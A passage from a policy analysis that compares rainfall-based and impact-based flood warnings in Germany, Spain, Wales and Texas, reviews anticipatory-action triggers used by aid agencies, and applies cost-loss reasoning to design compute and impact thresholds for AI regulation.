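Germany's weather service, DWD, issues warnings at four levels, based mainly on how much rain it expects. Reinert, Klopries and Schüttrumpf (2025), in *Meteorological and Hydrological Data as a Basis for Issuing Flood Warnings*, compared these warnings with rain and river gauge records. DWD's rain forecast before the Ahr flood was good enough to act on. DWD saw the first signs of the storm four days ahead and issued its top warning the day before the flood. Gauges in the Ahr's basin then measured 42 to 121 mm of rain on 14 July, when most of it fell.

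Rainfall was a poor guide to where people would die. Of the four river basins in the study, the Ahr basin got the least rain that week, about 110 to 140 mm, compared with 180 to 210 mm in the Erft basin. Yet 135 of the more than 180 deaths in Germany were in the Ahr valley. A warning based on rainfall alone would have ranked the Ahr basin last.

The state's flood service had a second trigger, based on river flow. Its four levels were flows that the river exceeds on average once every 2, 10, 20 and 50 years. At Altenahr, the only place on the Ahr with a forecast, the river passed all four between 14:15 and 16:30 on 14 July. At 17:17 the service forecast the highest level, which the river had reached 47 minutes earlier.

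The flood at Altenahr was one that occurs about once in 850 years, but the highest warning level was the same as for a 50-year flood. The service forecast a peak of about 7 metres, nearly twice the previous record of 3.71 metres, and the water rose above 10 metres. Even the 7-metre forecast should have caused alarm, but it described the water at one gauge and did not show which streets would flood. Germany had maps of flood-prone land, but the warning process did not use them. An impact-based system would have required someone to connect the forecast to the maps.

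The response was also late. Prosecutors initially believed that officials should have warned and evacuated people near the river by 20:30, according to Journal News' *German prosecutors launch probe over deadly floods*, but evacuation orders and app warnings reached residents only after 23:00. In 2024, the prosecutors closed the case without charges because they lacked evidence that quicker action would have prevented the deaths, according to DW's *German prosecutors drop probe over 2021 deadly flooding* (2024). That lack of evidence doesn't show that the delay was harmless. The state parliament's inquiry heard 226 witnesses and produced a 2,100-page report, according to DKKV, a German disaster-prevention body, but the opposition parties still attached dissenting statements.

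### Twelve and a half hours in Valencia

Spain's weather agency, AEMET, also sets its warning colours mainly by rainfall thresholds. It issued its red warning early on the morning of 29 October 2024 and extended it as the rain moved north. According to a chronology by the Basque news site Orain (2025), rescuers were reaching people trapped in vehicles by 10:30. The Poyo ravine overflowed at Chiva about an hour later. Around noon the University of Valencia stopped all activity, some eight hours before the public got an alert on their phones.

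The regional government was responsible for that alert, according to Ara's *Who's who at Cecopio, the agency that failed to prevent the DANA*. Officials called an emergency meeting at 15:00, but it didn't start until 17:00. A technician testified that he first heard at 18:36 of plans to send the alert, according to Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert states that it had been*. The officials argued over how alarming the text should be and whether it should tell people to go upstairs. They sent the alert at 20:11. Most of the victims had disappeared between 19:00 and 20:00, according to Safe Communities Portugal.

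The investigating judge has said that an alert at 17:20 could have been fully effective in saving lives, according to In Spain News' *Valencia flood inquiry report raises fresh questions over what officials knew*. The weather warning was already at its highest level, so a different trigger could not have raised it. The failure was in the decision to send the second alert, which no rainfall threshold or warning colour set off automatically.

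It is less clear who is to blame for that. The regional government says the river authority didn't warn it in time that the Poyo ravine was overflowing. But the technician's testimony suggests that the region's emergency staff received such a warning and didn't pass it to the meeting. The ravine carried water from Chiva down to the towns that flooded in the evening. A rainfall warning describes where rain will fall, but an impact-based warning might have helped those towns by describing where the water would go.

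### A yellow warning for Storm Bert

In Wales, the Met Office used expected impacts and their likelihood to choose a warning's colour. Its yellow warning for Storm Bert, issued three days ahead, meant a low likelihood of medium impacts. The Flood Forecasting Centre's worst-case rainfall scenario from the same day was very close to what fell, according to *The response to recent storms* (2025), an inquiry report by the Welsh Parliament's Climate Change, Environment, and Infrastructure Committee.

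The forecasters misjudged the effects of the rain. Met Office director Simon Brown told MPs that two fairly dry weeks had left the soil able to absorb more water, according to the BBC's *Met Office defends Storm Bert weather warning*. The centre also ran only one rainfall forecast at a time through its flood models. The results stayed close to the level needed for a higher warning, but forecasters were never confident enough to issue one. Russell Turner of the centre said it should be running 36 forecasts every 12 hours. The centre raised the flood risk to amber only on 24 November, after rivers had risen and flooding had begun.

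The Met Office had kept its own warning in line with the flood forecasts because it thought conflicting messages would confuse people. As a result, one weak flood forecast kept both warnings low. Brown told the inquiry that the Met Office was now considering whether the two warnings should sometimes differ.

A simple rainfall threshold might have done better. In February 2020, the Met Office issued a red warning for Storm Dennis in Rhondda Cynon Taf, the council area that includes Pontypridd. Rhondda Cynon Taf Council's *Storm Bert November 2024* (2025) shows that six of the eight gauges with records for both storms measured more rain in Bert. A rainfall threshold low enough to trigger a red warning before Dennis would probably have triggered one before Bert too, if forecasters had used the worst-case scenario. But the reasoning about dry soil had some basis, since rivers rose higher in Bert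 than in Dennis at only 3 of 11 stations, and the Taff at Pontypridd peaked 0.9 metres lower.

The warning also ended too early, at 06:00 on Sunday 24 November, and the council says the Met Office issued no other warning for its area. The heaviest rain fell between 05:00 and 08:00, and the Taff peaked at 09:15.

Councils' preparations largely followed the colour of the warning. Blaenau Gwent said it had not made the arrangements it normally would for an amber warning. Carmarthenshire saw no need for a joint call with the emergency services, partly because yellow warnings are common. Two weeks later, when the Met Office issued a red warning for Storm Darragh, agencies in the same area held two planning calls and arranged their command meetings before the wind arrived. However, a higher warning level for Storm Bert would not have prevented all the flooding. Brown told MPs that Rhondda Cynon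 Taf had prepared for Bert as if the warning were amber, and about 438 properties there still flooded.

### An alert at 01:14 in Texas

The US flash-flood warning for Kerr County carried the "considerable" damage tag, which triggers phone alerts automatically, without a committee decision. According to OPB (2025), the Kerr County Sheriff's Office first reported flooding at 04:35, 3 hours and 21 minutes after the alert. A timeline by the radio company Audacy includes flash-flood warnings as early as 23:41, which other timelines omit, and puts the flash flood emergency, the highest warning level, at 04:03.

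The forecast gave the right region but too little rain. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the previous afternoon's flood watch mentioned up to 7 inches (178 mm), but as much as 12 inches (305 mm) fell. At Hunt, the Guadalupe River rose 22 feet (6.7 metres) in two hours. A top-level warning at 01:14 might have persuaded more people, but it would have set off the same kind of phone alert.

Many people were asleep, and Kerr County's top official told CBS News that the county had no warning system of its own. County commissioners had discussed installing an outdoor flood warning system several times. Days after the flood, it was still unclear whether county officials had acted on the flood watch. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) examined federal staffing, coordination, forecasts and alerts.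 The trigger worked, but the available accounts don't show how many people died because no alert reached them and how many died because they or local officials didn't act on one.

### What four disasters can show

A criteria-based trigger can fail when an event goes beyond its highest threshold, as on the Ahr, and an impact-based trigger can produce a weak warning even when the rain forecast is good, as in Wales. Changing the trigger also doesn't help much if nobody acts on the highest warning level. PreventionWeb's *Enhancing warnings* summarises a report that found British warnings were robust but often failed because people did not act or acted ineffectively. Storm Bert fits that finding only partly, since several councils responded much as they normally do to a yellow warning.

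Four disasters can't show which kind of trigger fails less often, because they leave out false alarms and storms in which an early warning got people off the streets in time. If one country has 5 disasters in 100 severe storms and another has 5 in 20, each provides five case studies, but the second has disasters five times as often. Death tolls can't show this either, because the floods differed in size, speed and time of day.

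### When a good warning looks wrong

To compare triggers fairly, a weather service would have to check every warning, including those before storms that did little damage. This is harder for impact-based warnings because people's response can remove the evidence that a warning was right, as when owners move their cars before a flood.

When officials judge weather warnings by the damage that follows, good preparation can greatly increase the recorded share of false alarms. Suppose forecasters issue 20 amber warnings, and 12 of the storms would do significant damage if nobody prepared. The true share of false alarms is 8 in 20, or 40%. If people prepare so well that 4 of the 12 storms do only minor damage, an official who counts damage will record 12 false alarms in 20, or 60%. An official checking a rainfall threshold would not have this problem, because preparation doesn't change how much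 rain falls.

A weather service that checks its warnings only against wind speeds could report excellent results while people lose patience with it. If gusts reach 62 mph and do no damage, a warning with a 60 mph threshold was correct, but residents will remember it as a false alarm.

Records of damage are also slow and incomplete. The day after Storm Bert, ITV Wales' *Natural Resources Wales to review Storm Bert weather warnings* (2024) put the number of affected properties in Rhondda Cynon Taf at 200 to 300. The council's count of 438 required inspections and reports from residents, and was still provisional. Potter and colleagues say the main research gaps include missing data on some kinds of loss and how to count losses that people avoided.

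Even the time a flood began can be disputed. Natural Resources Wales issued a flood warning for the Taff at Pontypridd at 07:41. It says water started entering properties at 07:57, 16 minutes after the warning. Residents told the council that the river had come over its banks at about 06:00, which would make the warning about 1 hour and 40 minutes late. Both accounts could be true, because the agency judges its warnings by when water enters buildings, while residents could see it in the street. Whether the warning succeeded depends on which impact a checker uses.

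Measurements of the hazard are less reliable in extreme weather, which can destroy the instruments. Reinert and colleagues found that about a quarter of the river gauges they examined failed in the 2021 flood, including 5 of 8 on the Ahr. Eighteen rain gauges also failed. In Wales, leaves in one of the council's rain gauges probably made its reading too low. A criteria-based trigger that relies on live readings can therefore lose them when they are most needed.

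### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Forecasters often say they are cautious about issuing warnings because they fear false alarms. When members of the Welsh inquiry asked why there had been only 65 flood alerts before Storm Bert, Jeremy Parr of Natural Resources Wales warned of "crying wolf", according to Cwmbran Life. Some residents' comments seem to support this concern. One told the inquiry that anyone who took notice of every warning would never open their shop. Rico Orsi, who owns a café in Pontypridd, told the BBC that "we get yellow weather warnings all the time" and that he had expected just another bad day.

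People who ignore a yellow warning may still trust the forecasters. The Met Office issues about 500 warnings a year, and about 60% are for low impacts. If a "low likelihood" means a 20% chance, people who do nothing will be right four times out of five. If they are making a mistake, they are overlooking how bad the fifth case could be. The warning's colour makes this easier to do, because yellow covers several kinds of risk.

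The best-known evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from American tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared places by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings with no tornado. Using data from 1986 to 2004, they found that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Warning lead time had an effect of about the same size. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties simply by trading more false alarms for fewer missed tornadoes, or the reverse.

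*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports different results from four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where false alarms are common. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people there took protective action. People's guesses about the ratio were also unrelated to the real figure, which makes it harder to explain how the ratio could change their behaviour.

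Neither study is conclusive. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, the outcomes that matter most, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that their analysis did not capture. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they did. Both studied tornadoes, which give people minutes to respond and usually miss any particular house, so the results may not apply to a yellow rain warning issued three days ahead. False alarms probably have a modest effect in some places, but the evidence doesn't support treating every one as a serious loss of trust.

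Natural Resources Wales has since lowered the river level that triggers a flood warning at Pontypridd. This should give residents more time in the next flood like Storm Bert's, but it will also produce more warnings when the river rises without reaching their homes. Judging whether the new level is better will take years of records, including records of times when nothing floods.

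## What changes when a trigger binds an organisation instead of warning the public?

A weather warning advises people who want to stay safe, while a safety duty requires a company to do something that may cost it money. The closest parallel in weather is anticipatory action, also called forecast-based financing, in which aid agencies agree in advance which forecast will release money and what steps it will fund. Experience with it suggests that organisations act faster when they have settled the trigger, the steps and the money beforehand. It is less useful for choosing between impact-based and criteria-based triggers for AI. AI developers can change their models to stay under a threshold, which favours impact-based triggers. Three other differences mostly favour criteria-based triggers: developers hold most of the evidence, there are few large losses to learn from, and the companies under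 the duty create the hazard themselves.

### Money that waits for a forecast

*The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie et al., 2026) traces anticipatory action to the failure of early warnings to bring help reliably and in time. The UN's World Food Programme now uses this approach widely. In 2024 it paid out over $27 million under anticipatory action plans in 13 countries and supported 1.3 million people, according to its *10 Years of Action*.

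An aid agency is more like an AI developer than a householder is, because it is also an organisation that has to follow a written trigger and account for what it does. But the agency gets money to do its job when its trigger fires, which gives it some reason to expect a flood. A developer may lose time and sales when a safety duty is triggered, so it has some reason to find its model harmless.

### How the Uganda Red Cross chose a trigger

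*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross set a trigger for floods in the north-east of the country. Before setting the trigger, its staff consulted people in the affected areas, held workshops with volunteers, meteorologists and district officials, and then chose three actions they could take ahead of a flood.

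| Action | Time needed | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Bag food and other items and store them on high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

The time needed for each action determined how far ahead the forecast had to look.

Next, disaster managers said how often they would accept "acting in vain", meaning acting on a forecast when no flood follows. For these three actions, they agreed to accept it about half the time. They dropped a fourth action, evacuation, because about a quarter of them would not accept evacuating people in vain even once.

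The third step was to decide how much water counted as a flood. One of the rivers had no gauge, so the researchers used flows simulated by GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system. They compared these flows with 8 disaster records and 13 newspaper reports, and set the danger level at the 95th percentile, which the simulated flow exceeded on 5% of days. The simulated flow passed that level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, the years with recorded disasters. At a level below the 93rd percentile, years without disasters would also have counted as flood years. The researchers therefore used reports of damage to set the threshold, although the trigger depends only on the river's flow.

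The last step was to decide how likely a flood had to be before the Red Cross acted. The researchers calculated:

share of actions in vain = actions with no flood while they still helped ÷ all actions

Handing out chlorine tablets counts as a success if the flood comes 20 days later, even if the forecast had the wrong date. The researchers had only 2,014 days of data to compare with a gauge on a nearby river, so they resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how much the results might vary. If the Red Cross acted whenever the forecast chance of a flood reached 30%, there was a 24% risk that more than half its actions would be in vain. Waiting for a 70% chance lowered that risk only to 18%. The trigger first fired in November 2015, and one of the project areas later reported flooding.

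Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn that people often say 50% when they mean they aren't sure. The C/L rule from the first section is one way to check that figure. If an action costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, it is worth taking whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%, so most actions could reasonably be in vain. Managers who accept only half of actions being in vain may also be counting less visible harms, such as losing the trust of villagers who dug trenches for nothing.

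### Paying for false alarms in advance

Red Cross plans set money aside for events that occur about once every five years. PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols* lists three kinds of cost: staying ready each year, buying supplies in advance, and carrying out the actions. Money for the actions becomes available only when the trigger is reached.

Suppose the actions cost $200,000 each time, a serious flood comes every five years, and the trigger catches every flood but half of its activations are false alarms. It will fire twice in five years on average, so the actions will cost $80,000 a year instead of the $40,000 they would cost with a perfect forecast. A donor who accepted the $80,000 at the start has no reason to treat the first false alarm as a failure.

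Some of this preparation is useful later. In Mozambique, the Red Cross helped 1,500 households prepare for Storm Chalane. When Cyclone Eloise threatened the same districts a few weeks later, the households reinforced their homes and treated their water again, according to the Anticipation Hub, a platform for organisations that do this work.

A legislature could also state its tolerance for false alarms in advance. If it said that it expected perhaps 95 of every 100 tested models to be harmless, a series of harmless results would not look like proof that the law had failed. The evacuation example suggests that the tolerance should depend on the duty. Companies might accept many unnecessary tests but very few unnecessary bans on releasing a model.

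### A comparison of the two triggers

Aid agencies use impact data to decide where to act as well as when. The Bangladesh Red Crescent first concentrated its cyclone plan on 14 districts, chosen partly by the damage earlier cyclones had done there, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network. *The Future of Forecasts*, a guide the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre produced with the Met Office, includes a fictional flood forecast for an aid agency. The forecast gives both the time the river will pass the threshold and the share of people who will be affected, which is more than 40%.

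*Impact-Based Flood Early Warning for Rural Livelihoods in Uganda* (Mitheu, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) compares a hazard-based trigger with an impact-based one, which few studies of public warnings have done. The Uganda Red Cross's newer hazard-based trigger fires when the GloFAS flood forecast shows, five days ahead, a 60% to 70% chance of a flood of a size expected once in five years. For the impact-based trigger, the researchers added information on when floods damage crops and lowered the threshold at the times of year when farmers had most to lose, such as the harvest.

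The researchers tested both triggers on floods recorded in one district between 2007 and 2018. The impact-based trigger missed fewer floods, but the two fired on similar dates, so they concluded that an aid agency would act at the same time under either. Missing fewer floods is weak evidence for using crop data, because lowering a threshold for part of the year tends to catch more floods whatever the reason for lowering it. The researchers suggest the crop data may be more useful for protecting farmers' livelihoods than for emergency aid.

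### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, studied one of the largest tests of anticipatory action. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River enough money for about two weeks of food. A first trigger, on 4 July, started preparations, including phone calls to check people's details. A second, on 11 July, released the money because forecasters expected the river to pass 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Households received the cash an average of seven days before the water peaked in their area.

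WFP didn't choose the recipients at random. It paid through a single mobile-money company, bKash, and households on the same aid lists without a working bKash account got nothing. The researchers surveyed 6,803 households selected for the cash and 2,235 of those left out, mostly within the same villages. These are some of the results:

| Outcome | Households left out | Difference for households selected |
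|---|---|---|
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | 5.7 points higher |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 3.9 points higher |
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day, about three months later | 80% | 4 points higher |
| Life satisfaction out of 10, about three months later | 2.03 | 0.38 higher |
| An adult went a full day without eating during the flood | 29% | 18 points lower |

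The last result comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood, so it depends on people's memories. By then, the differences in life satisfaction and children's meals had disappeared, but adults in the selected households were still eating better.

The two groups were similar in most ways the researchers could measure, although the selected households were slightly better educated. The researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood, which may explain some of the difference. They also couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the warning it conveyed, since a family might take a sudden payment as a sign that a bad flood was coming. Most importantly, they compared early cash with no cash, so the study doesn't show how much better it was to send the money a week before the flood than a week after.

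The evidence on speed is clearer. After the 2019 flood, aid money from the same UN fund reached households about 100 days after the peak. In 2020, the UN released the money within hours of the second trigger because officials had completed all approvals beforehand, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. In Valencia, officials were still arguing over the text of an alert while the water rose. OpenAI likewise worked out many of its duties for Astra only after the model had reached the company's threshold.

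Acting quickly doesn't guarantee a benefit. The Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* describes a programme that gave household items to 855 people because of tropical storm Ana in January 2022. Researchers compared recipients with similar people who got nothing and found no statistically significant difference in health or lost possessions. With so few people, the study could easily have missed benefits as modest as those in Bangladesh.

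### Triggers that fire too late

A trigger can detect a disaster correctly and still fire too late. By June 2025, Red Cross societies had activated five plans under a simplified scheme, according to IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. The expected hazard occurred in three of the five cases: a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece. In two of them, the trigger fired much closer to the event than planned, and the societies missed chances to protect people.

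The managers in Uganda would have accepted two activations in vain out of five, but they might not have accepted late ones. If Uganda's trigger fired five days before a flood, volunteers would have time to dig trenches but not to finish moving food, which takes seven days. A simple count of misses and false alarms would still record the late trigger as a success.

IFRC reports that the national societies found it hardest to analyse past impacts and set the thresholds. They were working on familiar hazards, whereas a regulator setting a threshold for AI would have far less past damage to study.

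### Kaplow's rules and standards

Aid agencies choose their triggers in advance so that nobody has to argue about them during a flood, but lawmakers don't always do this. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two kinds of law. A rule sets out in advance what the law requires, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court or regulator to decide that case by case.

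Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, since each driver has to guess what a court would consider reasonable and each court has to decide. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the conduct recurs. Lawmakers pay to write a rule once, but people pay to interpret a standard every time it applies. Rules suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. On cost alone, a rule is better when:

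number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

Frontier models are few and unlike each other, which favours standards over rules. If a good rule costs $4.5 million more to write than a standard and saves $450,000 per model in expert analysis and legal argument, it breaks even after 10 models. Kumar and Manning's moving compute threshold would cover about 15 new models a year, so the rule would have to stay accurate for eight months to pay for itself. A threshold that needs rewriting every six months would cost more than deciding case by case. Rules are clearly cheaper for speed limits, which apply to millions of drivers for decades.

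The distinction between rules and standards doesn't quite match the one between criteria-based and impact-based triggers. A compute threshold is a rule, and a law that applied whenever expected harm was "unacceptable" would be a standard. But Canada's points system, which is meant to measure impact, is also a rule, because a department can look up the scoring before it starts. Kaplow also separates a law's complexity from when its content is settled, so a rule can be long and detailed, and a standard can be a single word.

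Two considerations reduce the advantage of standards for AI. First, some of the regulated conduct happens more often than model releases. A company may have to secure its model weights every day and report dozens of incidents a year, which would sooner justify the effort of writing a detailed rule for those duties. Second, Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a rule, when they can easily work out how it applies to them, than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. If a court decides what counted as reasonable care only after a catastrophe, its decision comes too late to protect the victims. A regulator could apply the standard before release instead, but it would need enough experts to judge every model in time.

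### Developers can respond to the threshold

An organisation can change its behaviour to stay below a trigger that binds it. For example, a developer that wants to avoid California's duties can plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. The payment trigger for the Jamuna, set just above 20.34 metres, had no effect on how high the river rose.

Weather records can show only so much about how well AI thresholds will work. Forecasters can test a threshold on past floods and expect similar accuracy in future, at least while the climate, the river and the buildings along it don't change much. A threshold tested on past AI models may become less accurate once it is law, because developers can adjust their models to stay below it. Suppose a threshold would have caught 18 of the last 20 dangerous models, and would catch 18 of the next 20 if developers didn't respond to it.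 If the developers of 6 of those 18 find ways to stay just below it without making their models safer, it will catch only 12.

An organisation bound by a trigger can reduce the danger as lawmakers intended, for example by training a weaker model. It can also make changes that mainly lower the measured quantity. Distillation can do this under a compute threshold, and extra reinforcement learning can do it under a loss limit.

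This difference favours impact-based triggers, because a developer can lower the actual expected harm only by making the harm less likely or less severe, which is the purpose of the law. But a developer that produces its own estimate can also lower that estimate by making optimistic assumptions, so the advantage depends on someone else making or checking it.

### The developer holds most of the evidence

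Outsiders can check whether a flood happened. Pople and colleagues used satellite images to estimate when the water peaked in each village area, then compared those estimates with river data and local people's accounts. None of this evidence belonged to anyone who stood to lose money if the trigger fired.

With AI, the company under the duty usually has the training records, test results and logs of customer use. It can decide which experiments to run, which results to emphasise and, under a case-by-case standard, which evidence to show the regulator first. Weather services also have disagreements about evidence, as the dispute over the ravine in Valencia shows, but they don't rely on a regulated company for their measurements.

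Criteria-based triggers are better suited to binding an organisation, provided outsiders can check the measurement. An auditor can check a compute figure against the developer's hardware records or, with access to the model, repeat a capability test. An estimate of expected harm would still contain guesses even after the auditor had read all the evidence.

### There are few large losses to learn from

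The researchers in Uganda had disaster records and newspaper reports, but still too little data to be confident about the trigger. AI has caused some costly incidents, but almost none of the catastrophes that the new laws are meant to prevent.

A record without catastrophes may not show that the risk is too low to justify a duty. Suppose companies have released 200 frontier models without a catastrophe. If every model carried the same independent risk, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 1.5% per model. In the first section's example, a duty was worth imposing at a risk of only 0.1%. Ruling out a 0.1% risk would take about 3,000 models without a catastrophe, and by then the models would be very different from the first 200.

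Long experience of a hazard doesn't solve this problem when the next event is much larger. Communities in Mozambique had lived with cyclones for generations, but Cyclone Idai in 2019 was far larger than their systems were designed for, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action*. A new AI model may likewise have abilities that no earlier model had.

The lack of losses favours criteria-based triggers, but only because they can operate without a loss estimate. A regulator can tell whether a model has passed 10^26 FLOP without knowing how dangerous such models are. It is much harder to justify setting the threshold at 10^26 rather than 10^25, because regulators have no equivalent of the newspaper reports that showed which river levels caused damage. If companies had to report near misses, such as break-ins that did little damage, regulators could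 learn which abilities and release conditions tend to come before harm, as aid agencies learn from small floods.

### The company that gets the warning creates the hazard

People who receive a flood warning can move their cars but can't stop the flood, whereas an AI developer can reduce the hazard itself by delaying a release, adding safeguards or not training the model. A duty on developers is therefore potentially more powerful than any weather warning, but it also requires them to give up something they want to sell.

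A household that ignores a warning risks its own property, but much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss. The safeguard is worthwhile for society if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguard is worthwhile for the company only if the chance is above 2%. When the chance is between 0.2% and 2%, the company has a financial reason not to act even if it understands the risk perfectly.

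The experiments on how the public responds to warnings are of little help here, since a developer may already know more about the danger than the regulator does. A law has to compel the developer to act, and a company facing a large fine or a blocked release will probably challenge the decision. A regulator can more easily prove in court that a training run exceeded a fixed threshold than that the expected harm was too high, which favours criteria-based triggers for duties that companies have strong reasons to resist.

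The drawback of a compute trigger is that developers get no credit for reducing the danger in other ways, such as keeping the model on their own guarded computers.

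## How can one rule use both criteria and expected impact?

A rule can use a simple criterion to decide which developers a regulator should look at, and an estimate of impact to decide what those developers must do. Combining them makes sense because some safety duties cost far more than others, and a cheap duty needs much less evidence to justify it than an expensive one.

### The cost-loss model

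The C/L rule from the first section is to act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. It comes from the cost-loss model, which weather researchers have used in some form since the 1920s. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios researchers have estimated for real decisions, including 0.125 for gritting roads and 0.03 for protecting raisins as they dry. At those ratios, road crews should grit when the chance of ice is above 1 in 8, and raisin growers should protect their crop when the chance of damaging weather is above about 1 in 33. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as a typical range for severe weather.

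A single yes-or-no forecast can't suit all these users. Richardson examined a five-day-ahead forecast of whether more than 1 millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Forecasts that gave a probability helped far more users, because each could choose the probability at which to act. A law that imposes all its duties at one threshold has the same weakness as the yes-or-no forecast, since the threshold will be too high for some duties and too low for others.

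### Notifying a regulator and delaying a release

Two duties with invented costs show how large the difference can be. Assume that a dangerous model would cause a $5 billion loss.

| Duty | Cost to the developer | Loss prevented if the model is dangerous | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | $20,000 | 1%, or $50 million | 0.0004 |
| Delay release for three months to add safeguards | $300 million | 50%, or $2.5 billion | 0.12 |

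If 1 in 100 models above a compute threshold is dangerous, every developer above it should notify the regulator, because 0.01 is far greater than the 0.0004 probability needed to justify notification. But compute alone can't justify delaying any of these models, because 0.01 is less than the 0.12 needed to justify a delay. Both conclusions would hold if the true share were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The regulator can therefore require notification based on a crude criterion, and a better estimate of the share would probably not change either conclusion.

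To justify delaying a model, the regulator needs evidence about that particular model. Suppose an assessment flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models above the compute threshold, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so about 15% of the flagged models would be dangerous. Delaying the flagged models would be worthwhile because it would cost about $17.7 billion and prevent $22.5 billion in losses. Delaying all 1,000 would cost $300 billion and prevent $25 billion. If the assessment instead flagged 20% of harmless models, only about 4% of the flagged models would be dangerous, too few to justify the delays.

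### Unknown probabilities and irreversible harm

The cost-loss model needs reliable probabilities. Forecasters can improve their probabilities by comparing past forecasts with what happened, but AI regulators have no such record for catastrophes. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that plans built on one forecast tend to end in deadlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or in overconfidence, because the future turns out differently. One alternative is to test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures and choose one that does reasonably well in most of them. The notification duty would easily pass this test, since it is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 2,500.

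Irreversible harm is a more basic problem, because the C/L rule minimises average losses over many decisions, and someone ruined by the first loss doesn't benefit from a good long-run average. *Meteorology 5540*, a set of University of Utah course notes, warns students that a catastrophe can be too unlikely to justify action under the rule, yet could still ruin their client.

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that how often a forecaster should issue warnings depends on which losses they want to reduce. In one example, a damaging event happens on 1 day in 30, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A forecaster minimising average losses would issue warnings on 8% of the days without an event, while one limiting losses in an unusually bad month would issue them on 23% of those days. For extremely rare events, minimising average losses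 means hardly ever issuing a warning.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A legislature has good reason to restrict an irreversible step like this at a lower probability of harm than C/L. How much lower depends on how large a guaranteed cost people will accept to avoid a disaster.

### From a cheap screen to a fixed duty

A two-stage law would work as follows. The EU's sequence of presumption and rebuttal and Anthropic's draft federal bill already contain parts of it.

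The first stage is a screen with several inexpensive criteria, and meeting any one of them brings a developer into view. A compute threshold alone would miss too much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some systems may be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute thresholds count training but attach no duties to the computation a model uses when it runs, which can also make it more capable. A screen could therefore include:

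- training compute above 10^25 FLOP;
- success on a short, standard test of dangerous skills;
- use in a listed field, such as medicine.

For systems that a company uses only internally, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests criteria based on what the system does. These include whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. If a system meets any criterion, its developer would have two weeks to register it and would then have to report incidents.

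In the second stage, the regulator sets the level of duty based on an impact assessment. The developer supplies the evidence, and an outside assessor chosen by the regulator estimates the harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites a legal scholar's criticism that developers under the EU AI Act largely certify their own systems.

An assessor's own interests can also distort the result. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) extended the cost-loss model to four colours of rain warning by choosing the colour with the lowest average loss. It used invented losses for a typical member of the public and for a forecaster worried about embarrassment. A red warning followed by very little rain counted as a loss of 25 points for the member of the public and 70 for the forecaster. The three highest of eight forecast categories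 produced a red warning when the model used the public's losses, but none did when it used the forecaster's. A law should therefore state whose losses the assessor must count, and should include people who never use the system.

The law would fix the duties at each level in advance. The dollar figures here are invented.

| Level | Upper estimate of yearly harm | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $10 million | Stay registered and report incidents |
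| 2 | $10 million to $500 million | Also pass outside tests suited to the danger, with a yearly audit |
| 3 | Over $500 million, or a credible route to mass deaths | Also get approval before release or wider use |

The level depends on the upper end of the assessor's range, so withholding evidence leads to stricter duties. The provision on mass deaths covers disasters too unlikely to produce a large yearly average.

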